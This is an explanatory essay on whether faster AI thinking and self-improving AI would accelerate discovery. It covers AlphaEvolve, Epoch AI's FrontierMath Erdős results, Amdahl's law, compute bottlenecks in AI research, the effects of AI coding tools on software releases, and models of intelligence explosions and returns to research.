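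A running time shows that a version is slow but not why, so the system has a language model read the solver's records before proposing a change. For example, a large number of subproblems may mean that the relaxed problem is too loose. The system also keeps notes on which changes helped and which failed. The versions it found made the solver up to 5.5 times faster. A sample of 48 is tiny compared with the number of possible programs, so the language model and its diagnoses did nearly all the narrowing of the search. Agreement on 100 small problems doesn't prove that a new version is equivalent to the old one, so an incorrect version could still pass.

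Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve reports tests on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm.

The paper also compares AlphaEvolve with FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that used small language models and needed millions of proposals. AlphaEvolve used stronger models and needed only thousands. Its results got worse when the researchers stopped feeding good programs back into the loop, and when they used only a small model. DeepMind was testing its own system, but the results suggest that better proposals can save far more work than a typical hardware upgrade.

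The loop works best when the score rises gradually, like the counter on the panel of switches. A proof checker accepts only complete proofs, so it is more like the panel's lamp. Another system searched for formal proofs of 353 statements based on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and settled nine of them. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements came from seven problems, and that the system had unambiguously resolved only four of those problems.

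### Sixty-eight open problems

Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Some have occupied mathematicians for decades, while others attracted little attention and turned out to be easy. In August 2026 Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of them, chose 68 open problems that he considered difficult and important.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how five AI models performed on these problems. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It could use mathematical software and an offline library of papers, but not the internet. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

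OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and across all of its attempts Astra solved five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
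| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other problems | 0 of 172 | |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times the cost of the original run, which was about $20,000. The extra spending raised the number of solved problems from two to five. Epoch AI did not design the extra attempts as a controlled experiment, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much extra spending helps.

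The results fit the uneven mix of difficulty that Schaeffer and colleagues described. Problems 74 and 126 needed no repeated attempts. Problems 1, 548 and 571 benefited from repeated attempts and larger budgets, since every successful attempt cost more than $300. Problem 1, one of Erdős's earliest, dates from 1931 and concerns how tightly one can pack whole numbers if every selection of them must have a different total.

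The other 56 problems had about three attempts each, too few to show that any particular one is beyond Astra. If Astra had a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail all three about a third of the time. But if it had a 2% chance per attempt on every one of the 56, all 172 attempts would fail only about 3% of the time, so the average chance is probably below 2%. At roughly $1,000 an attempt, a problem with a 1% chance would cost about $100,000 to solve on average.

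Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, each time for less than $300, while the other four models failed at both, so its lead of two problems to zero is probably not just luck. Sol's prices were about half of Astra's, so the same budget bought about twice as much text. On these two problems, the quality of the model clearly mattered more than a factor of two in computing. Epoch AI gave the other models only one attempt at each problem, so nobody knows whether a hundred or a thousand attempts would have made up the difference.

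A pricing mistake provides a small test of how much a larger budget alone helps. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the original run calculated Astra's costs using Sol's lower prices, so its attempts could actually cost up to about $570. They counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at Astra's true prices. The extra money produced one more solution, to problem 1.

The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another famous Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a result that Lean's library didn't contain. A model could therefore find a correct argument and still run out of money before finishing the formal version.

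Company announcements can make such results look cheaper. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company's estimate that the text needed to find all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at Sol's prices, or about $200 each. That is similar to the cost of Astra's cheaper successes in Epoch AI's tests, where failed attempts accounted for most of the spending.

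After a result passes Lean's check, mathematicians must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the answer matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). None of the ten results had gone through peer review at the time.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Another system or a larger effort could therefore solve at least some of the problems that Astra had failed to solve, but we can't tell which of the two made the difference from solutions found outside the fixed-budget test. It would help to measure how the number of solutions grows with the budget for each attempt and with the number of attempts, as Adamczewski and Bloom suggest.

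## Would an AI that thinks a thousand times faster make discoveries a thousand times faster?

An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would make discoveries a thousand times faster only if thinking took almost all of the time a discovery needs. A chess program or a solver searches a space that somebody has already set up. A researcher also has to choose a question, run experiments, wait for the results and get other people to check them, and faster thinking shortens only some of these steps.

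In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, such a system would do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of AI, argues that existing hardware allows even higher speeds. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Even if it took 1,000 transistor operations in a row to do the work of one firing, a computer could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. This argument is about what physics allows, and it assumes that somebody knows how to arrange the transistors. Nobody knows how many operations it takes to work out whether a neuron should fire, and the supplement offers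 only a guess that it is not well over a thousand in a row.

A speed superintelligence would try the same ideas as a person, in the same order, only sooner, so it is not a better searcher in the sense of earlier sections. Extra speed might not help it with ideas that its kind of mind cannot grasp. Yudkowsky gives the example of an immortal mouse, which would still get less out of its thinking than people get out of theirs over any period that matters to us.

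### Discoveries that build on earlier ones

The best argument for the value of speed is that many discoveries have to happen in order. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before the discovery of electricity. Yudkowsky calls this serial causal depth. Hiring more researchers does little to shorten such a sequence, because they can't start on a later step until someone has finished the earlier ones.

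Computers can carry out very long sequences of steps in a short time. If people had talked nonstop for the last 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks. Yudkowsky estimates that an ordinary processor from 2013 could carry out about 100 trillion steps in a day, each depending on the one before, though each step is far simpler than a remark.

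He contrasts this kind of progress with a flat search space, where every discovery is one step away from what people already know. Suppose a field has 20 discoveries to make. Each takes one researcher a year: ten months trying out ideas, which a team can divide up, and two months absorbing the results, which it can't. In a flat space, 1,000 researchers can split into 20 teams of 50 and work on all the discoveries at once. In a deep space, each discovery depends on the previous one, so all 1,000 have to work on the same one at a time.

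| | Flat space | Deep space |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 20 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 researchers | 2.2 months | 40 months |
| One researcher thinking 1,000 times faster | 7 days | 7 days |

Depth makes the crowd about 18 times slower but makes no difference to the fast thinker, provided that the work consists entirely of thinking.

Yudkowsky argues that real research is deep, citing the fact that Intel had not doubled its research staff to produce new generations of chips twice as fast. He infers that Intel expected its largest gains to come from discoveries that could not be made until current ones were complete. Cost may also explain the decision, since Intel was already spending about 17% of its sales on research and development.

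More generally, he argues that science has gained far more from extra decades than from extra scientists. He admits this is an impression of fields he mostly doesn't know well. Extra scientists could also have added less because of poor organisation, such as researchers duplicating work or funders choosing the wrong projects. If so, a large group of AI copies might avoid the problem, and faster thinking would have less of an advantage over more copies.

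Yudkowsky nevertheless thought faster hardware was unlikely to be a key continuing factor in an AI's progress. He expected better algorithms to matter more, and expected an AI to spread onto existing computers instead of waiting for a new generation of chips. The serial speed of processors had also barely risen since 2004. He still expected very fast thinking to arrive at some stage, because processors already take steps much faster than brains do.

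### The parts of a project that don't speed up

The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the main limit on such gains in 1967, when he was considering how much faster a program runs if only part of it can use extra processors. The same reasoning applies to research. If a share p of a project's time goes on thinking, and that part runs k times faster, the whole project runs

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

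times faster. Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. Thinking a thousand times faster cuts the nine years to about three days, but the year of experiments remains, so the project finishes only about ten times sooner.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
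| 90% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 999 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time, faster thinking can't speed up the project by more than 1/(1 − p). The first thousand-fold speed-up in thinking may therefore help a great deal and the next one hardly at all. In exhaustive search, by contrast, each thousand-fold speed-up adds the same small amount to the size of the largest problem a searcher can handle.

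Faster thinking helps most in mathematics, because mathematicians' work is mostly thinking. Even there, other people have to check the result. If a proof takes a year to find and referees need another month to check it, a prover who thinks a thousand times faster will have a checked proof only about 13 times sooner. Writing the proof in Lean, so that a computer can check it, could remove most of that month.

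Designing a chip involves both thinking and waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that a new chip takes 24 months: 12 months of thinking, 6 of waiting for computer simulations and 6 for two rounds of manufacturing, because the first round reveals faults. Thinking a thousand times faster cuts the total to about 12 months. If the extra thought also finds the faults before the first round, so one round is enough, the total falls to about 9 months. If the designers can also run the simulations ten times faster by using more computers, it falls to about 3.6 months.

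Particle physics gains least from faster thinking. The European laboratory CERN approved its Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and announced in 2012 that experiments there had found the Higgs boson. If physicists and engineers had spent a fifth of those 18 years only thinking, a thousand-fold speed-up would have brought the discovery forward by about three and a half years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) predict that AI researchers will speed up progress most in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

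Yudkowsky suggests that fields whose instruments sit idle are short of thinking time. Most laboratories close overnight so that their researchers can sleep, whereas particle physicists and astronomers schedule every minute of their apparatus. He concludes that instruments don't limit most areas of research. But closing overnight shows only that researchers' time is currently scarcer than instrument time. If people cause 90% of a laboratory's delay, faster thinking could make its work at most ten times faster, because the other 10% of the delay would remain.

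He adds that investors have had little reason to pay for faster instruments while slow human brains held research back, but that they would if instruments became the limit. Building those instruments would still take longer than rewriting a program.

### When thinking can replace experiments

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed number of experiments, but a researcher with more time to think may need fewer. Suppose a machine has failed, there are 1,000 possible faults, and each test takes a week. Checking the faults one at a time takes about 500 weeks on average. A researcher who works out how to rule out half of the remaining faults with each test needs only ten weeks. Nine tests can't reliably find the fault, however long the researcher thinks, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 512 faults.

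Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test several rounds of improvements. But an accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many improvements at once.

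Someone first has to make the simulator accurate, which may take years of experiments. AlphaFold 2's predictions likewise depended on decades of laboratory work.

In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that if thinking alone could solve protein structure prediction, molecular nanotechnology (building machines out of individual molecules) would probably follow very soon. AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem for natural proteins in 2020, and no such technology has followed. This doesn't refute his claim, which was about what a superintelligent AI could do with the solution, but it does show that removing one bottleneck can leave others that are just as restrictive.

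### Would fast AI researchers run short of computing?

The sharpest dispute about bottlenecks concerns research on AI itself. Its experiments need computers rather than telescopes or factories, but they use enormous amounts of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Researchers who thought a thousand times faster but had the same computers might simply have to wait for results.

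Economists describe such cases with a formula that includes Amdahl's law. If researchers do k times as much thinking and the amount of computing stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of

S = [(1 − p) + p × k^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where p is the weight of thinking in research and ρ measures how easily thinking can replace computing. With ρ = −1, this is exactly Amdahl's law. For any negative ρ, the gain has a ceiling. As ρ approaches 0, the ceiling disappears and S becomes k^p.

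The result depends heavily on ρ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses ρ = 0 for research in general and p = 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. A thousand times as much thinking then multiplies research effort by 1,000^0.7, or about 126, before any allowance for duplicated work. Amdahl's law with the same p gives a factor of only 3.3.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out both sides of the argument as it applies to AI research, giving thinking and computing equal weight. The table adds the gain from a thousand times as much thinking.

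| Value of ρ | Where it comes from | Gain from 1,000 times as much thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Amdahl's law | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | Epoch AI, based on US manufacturing | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | Low end of Forethought's likely range | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | High end of Forethought's likely range | 32 | none |

Economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a ceiling between 2 and 100. Forethought objects that these estimates come from industries where the ratio of workers to machines varied only about twofold, and that they measure the effect of more workers rather than faster or cleverer ones. It also argues that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same computers.

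Sceptics reply that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, and that these need more computing power as models grow. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, but algorithms did not improve more slowly. This is a good reason to doubt that progress strictly requires experiments of that size. Forethought's belief that the ceiling is above 30 is less secure, because it is based on judgement and conversations with AI researchers. Forethought puts the chance that AI research could still accelerate dramatically on fixed hardware at 10% to 40%.

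*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to settle the question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. It estimates the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly companies shift between staff and computing as their relative prices change. A value above 1 means thinking can replace computing well enough to avoid a ceiling, and a value below 1 means it can't.

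Their simpler model gave 2.58. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as would be expected if computing could do some of the staff's work. Their other model counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing. Those experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, yet their share of spending also grew, which suggests that nothing could replace them. This model gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without more experiments.

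The data can't show which model is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that each company's ratio of research computing to training computing stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff time and computing, or at least ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of either.

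In the absence of such experiments, some forecasters rely on thought experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing:

- SlowCorp has one week, 800 staff and nobody better than today's median researcher.
- NormalCorp has a year and 4,000 staff, like a future leading AI company.
- AutomatedCorp has the equivalent of 50 years and 200,000 staff, all as good as the best researchers.

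They guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of the time. They argue that moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should therefore help about as much, and their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would improve algorithms 20 times faster than NormalCorp. AutomatedCorp would need 2,500 times as many hours of work, and better staff, to achieve this. If we ignore the difference in staff quality, this corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12 with equal weights, which is within Forethought's range.

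The weak point is the assumption that the two steps are alike. Greenblatt and Lifland consider a wheat farmer, who would lose most of a crop with a hundredth of the water but gain little from a hundred times as much. They doubt that AI companies are in the same position, because the computing used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and its ratio to staff has not settled at any one level. But nobody has tested the effect of much faster researchers, so the 20-fold figure remains a guess.

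Trammell identifies a limit that would remain even if computing were plentiful. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more computers allow more runs but don't shorten each one. A company also can't avoid working in sequence by trying every possible model at once. A model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and with today's technology, storing them all would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to learn from one run before choosing the next.

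### What happened when coding became faster

Software development offers evidence of what happens when AI speeds up one stage of a process. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not, and counted their commits, which are saved changes to a program. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding interactive coding agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

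The number of software releases rose by only 30%. If Amdahl's law applied exactly, these figures would mean that coding had taken about 36% of the work behind a release, and that even infinitely fast coding would raise the number of releases by no more than 56%. These estimates are rough, because AI tools may also have changed how much work goes into each commit.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which corresponds to a ρ of −3, a tighter bottleneck than Amdahl's law implies. This can happen when people and AI systems work at the same time, so that output depends mostly on whichever is slower. Four large app marketplaces gained a moderate number of new apps, but total app use didn't increase.

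People still do code review, in which another programmer reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company with a "2x" mandate, and its title describes the problem. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra work per change is modest, so most of the pressure on reviewers probably comes from the number of changes.

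AI can also help with reviewing. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review, but far fewer let it write review comments on its own. The results don't suggest that AI review had solved the problem of having too many changes to check, but they are correlations, and interviews suggest that the developers with the most to review may have been the most likely to adopt AI.

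Developers can also relieve the bottleneck by reviewing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. For changes with signs of AI use, the typical review rate was about 8 percentage points lower, though the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30%, compared with about 50% for the same group in early 2024. Skipping review gets code out sooner, but errors a reviewer would have caught may take longer to find and fix.

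## Can small gains in search add up to a large advantage?

The benefit of faster search could be large even if the searcher solves only slightly larger problems or finishes a project only a few months sooner. The argument that Gwern reconstructs rules this out by assuming that solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward, and that slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences. Complexity theory supports neither assumption, because it measures the work needed to find a solution, not the solution's value.

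### Contests

A contest often rewards whoever is better, however small the difference. Even where extra speed helped Stockfish 8 least, a tenfold speed-up gave the faster copy an expected score of 61% per game. Suppose 60% of games are draws, so the faster copy wins 31% and loses 9%. In a match of 24 games, it would finish ahead about 96% of the time and behind about 2%. On average, it would earn 61% of the prize money if the organisers paid by the point, but nearly all of it if the winner took everything.

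Gwern makes the same point with Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2,882, and the chess program Komodo, rated 3,358 in 2016. The 476-point gap gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game, and Gwern calculates that it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. This calculation ignores draws by treating the expected score as the chance of winning. Draws could make the match even more one-sided. If Komodo won 88% of games and drew the rest, it would fail to win a match only when all five games were drawn, about once in 40,000 matches.

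These results depend on repetition. In a single contest of independent draws, a searcher 10% faster than its rival wins only 52% of the time.

A small saving can also be large compared with a company's profit. Gwern suggests that a delivery company could gain a major advantage by removing the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its planning, because its profit margin is only a few per cent. If a company takes in $100 million and spends $97 million, cutting its costs by 1% raises its profit from $3 million to almost $4 million. But better search can save that much only if the existing plans waste that much. The best known tour of 1.9 million cities is within 0.0471% of the optimum. If the company's routes were already that close, and all its costs were proportional to their length, perfect routes would raise its profit by at most about 1.5%.

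### Gains that accumulate

Gwern objects to the premise about long-term consequences, arguing that small advantages can compound. An investor who earns 8% a year instead of 7% has 59% more money after 50 years. Advantages can also multiply across the stages of a single project. A researcher who does each of ten stages 10% better than a rival gets a final result 2.6 times as good.

Gwern also argues from the evolution of brains. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as good at anything, and a person has about 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet people have transformed the planet. This is good evidence that diminishing returns can lead to large consequences. It is weaker evidence about computing power alone, because people also rely on language, tools and knowledge from earlier generations, and because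 elephants, by Gwern's count, have about three times as many neurons as people.

### Thresholds

Sometimes extra search changes nothing until it reaches a certain point. Suppose a chess program can force checkmate in six of its own moves, which means looking 11 half-moves ahead, but it has time to look only nine ahead. If each extra half-move multiplies the work by 6, the program needs to be 36 times faster to find the checkmate, which would win the game. A tenfold speed-up would add only one half-move, which might make no difference in this position.

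Prices can create thresholds too. If a company pays a person $30 to check a document, an AI system that does the same work may get none of the business at $31 and all of it at $29. Gwern gives the example of self-driving cars, where a small difference in reaction times could push human drivers out of the market.

But a threshold can also make a large improvement useless. A machine a million times faster than the one that searched DES keys in 1998 still couldn't find a 128-bit key by guessing.

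### When the prize is not a contest, or rivals get faster too

Many rewards don't depend on beating anyone. If a new medicine cures 51% of patients instead of 50%, it helps one more patient in every hundred, whatever other companies are selling. In such cases a small improvement brings a small reward, unless the improvement accumulates or crosses a threshold.

Rivals can also buy speed. If both copies of a chess program become ten times faster, each copy's expected score is again 50%. A company that gains an advantage by renting more computers may lose it when its competitors do the same.

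The value of a head start depends on how fast everyone is improving. If two companies double their capability every year and one is six months ahead, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If both double it every month, the same six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warns that AI systems which speed up AI research could widen the gap in this way, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

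### Naam's model of self-improvement

Yudkowsky introduces the question of self-improvement with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which physicists in Chicago built from layers of uranium and graphite in 1942. Enrico Fermi had calculated that 56 layers would not sustain a reaction but 57 would. When the team ran the completed reactor, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If the average had been just below 1, the reaction would have levelled off. Yudkowsky asks whether each improvement to an AI would lead to more than one further improvement of the same size, though he doesn't claim that AI will behave like uranium.

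Naam argues that small gains would not add up to a large advantage. If the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows as its square, he writes, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. This figure fits a rule in which a designer of intelligence I can produce an intelligence of √I. If the team's intelligence is 1, the AI's is 2, and the AI can produce √2, or about 1.41, which is 71% of 2. But by the same rule, the team could have produced only an intelligence of 1, so it could not have built the AI.

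In a second post, Naam starts with a designer of intelligence 1 that can create an intelligence of 2, which avoids this inconsistency. Under quadratic difficulty, an intelligence of 2 is 2² = 4 times as hard to design as an intelligence of 1. If a designer's output is proportional to its intelligence, a designer of intelligence I can handle a difficulty of 4I and so produces √(4I) = 2√I. Other assumptions about difficulty give different sequences:

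| Difficulty of designing intelligence x | Intelligence of successive designs | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2, 4, 8, 16 | none |
| x² | 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 | 4 |
| x³ | 2, 2.5, 2.7, 2.8 | 2.8 |
| eˣ | 2, 2.7, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.1 |

The limit is lower for x³ than for eˣ because x³ grows faster over this short range. The table supports Naam's claim that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway, provided every designer has the same time and hardware.

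Gwern objects that an AI would never have to design a successor worse than itself, because it could copy itself. With n times the hardware, n copies that worked together without any loss would produce 2√(nI), and the limit under quadratic difficulty would rise from 4 to 4n. Real copies would duplicate some of one another's work, and the extra hardware would cost money, but the model's limit is low largely because it holds hardware fixed.

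Gwern also points out that an AI doesn't have to keep improving forever to matter. Even at Naam's limit of 4, the machine would be four times as good at designing AI as the whole team that started the process.

### A sequence that settles immediately

In Yudkowsky's "fizzle" scenario, an AI that spends an amount of work w on improving itself gains only log(w). It then adds that gain to its original work and tries again, which gives log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the sequence is

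6.90776, 6.91464, 6.91465, …

The first reinvestment adds about 0.007 and the second about 0.000007. The AI is almost finished improving after one round.

This result depends both on the logarithm and on the assumption that the gain is added to the original work, where 7 extra units make little difference to 1,000. If the gain instead multiplies the AI's output, a gain of 6.9 lets it do 6,900 units of work in the next round. If each new gain then replaces the previous one, the sequence becomes 6.9, 8.8, 9.1, and settles just above 9.1. If the gains compound, the amount of work goes from 1,000 to about 6,900, then 61,000, then 670,000, and keeps growing.

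### When does growth accelerate?

Economists have a more general way to compare the growing difficulty of research with the growing ability to do it. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use the equation

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ,

where A is the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of a program, and I is the amount of research effort. The left side is the growth rate of A. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time, and θ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, perhaps because they duplicate work.

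When research effort grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. This ratio is the return to research, r. Each doubling of research effort yields r doublings of A.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research, their hardware is fixed, and A is the efficiency of their software. Doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so I rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. In that case r is above 1, which means each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of productivity.

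For example, suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If r = 2, the next three doublings take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. If r = 0.8, they take 14, 17 and 20 months. Progress continues in both cases but speeds up only in the first.

Taken literally, the equation with r = 2 predicts infinite efficiency after 41 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that this would require the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink towards zero. If designing, training and testing a new system always takes some minimum time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite in finite time.

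### Estimates of the return to research

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated the return to research for the whole US economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Erdil and colleagues reanalysed those data and estimated the return for Stockfish. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a higher figure for software, which it attributes to the Erdil study.

| Field | Estimate of r | Effect of doubling research input |
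|---|---|---|
| US productivity, Bloom and colleagues | 0.32 | 25% higher productivity |
| US productivity, Erdil and colleagues | 0.25 | 19% higher productivity |
| Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 1.8 times the efficiency |
| Software in several fields, *GATE* | 1.25 | 2.4 times the efficiency |

The estimates for the whole economy are far below 1, while those for software fall on both sides of it.

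None of these estimates is precise. From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%. The two rose together so steadily that, for estimating λ and β separately, Erdil and colleagues compare the 67 years of data to about three independent observations. They couldn't rule out that research input, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity. The estimate of r is more reliable, but only if we already believe that research input affects productivity.

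The return to software research is also hard to measure. For chess, analysts could count only the people working on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing programs. The narrower group usually grows faster in a young field, which makes the return look lower. Leaving out the growth in computing power for experiments makes the return look higher, because it credits researchers with progress that partly came from hardware.

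### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI could accelerate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people:

- The claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
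- Energy, money and the laws of physics limit hardware.
- Performance has grown much more slowly than computing power.

Thorstad also argues that the leading defences of such an explosion rest on little evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supported this by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of a field can't show what will happen once the easy discoveries have been made. The objection is strong because the disagreement is about whether fast growth would last.

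His second reason is less decisive, because acceleration is possible even when ideas get harder to find (β above zero), as long as λ is larger than β. Thorstad's main example, computer chips, illustrates this. He cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteen-fold from 1971 to 2014, so keeping up the pace took about 18 times as much research. But the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or more than 21 times over the period, while research effort doubled about four times. That gives an r of about 5, well above the threshold. This figure depends on a disputed measure of research effort, and more transistors don't necessarily mean more intelligence. Even so, the example doesn't show that diminishing returns would stop an acceleration.

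For his last reason, Thorstad cites the finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But Elo ratings are logarithmic, and at the historical rate, each tenfold increase in computing power multiplied the ratio of a program's points to a fixed opponent's by about four. That ratio still grows more slowly than computing power, so Thorstad is right about the direction, but calling the gain linear makes it look smaller than it is.

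The bottleneck objection is harder to answer, since experiments could limit AI research however fast AI systems think. There are also physical limits, but we can't tell from them where growth would stop. Thorstad warns against projecting fast growth forward. A 1960 model of world population projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Instead, the growth rate began to fall within about a decade, though the population has more than doubled since 1960. AI progress could likewise slow after a short acceleration and still have large consequences. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge.

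### Is AI research accelerating itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate in September 2026 whether AI progress had become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation has three steps:

1. The efficiency of AI algorithms and the amount of research effort had both been tripling each year, so they set the return to research at 1.
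2. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. Those 4.5 points must then double research productivity to keep the loop going, which requires a gain of about 15% per point.

The actual gain appears to be smaller than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff estimated that a newer model made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, while a gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Another survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point.

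But this conclusion is sensitive to how fast algorithms improve and how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. If progress were 10 times a year and research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may now be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

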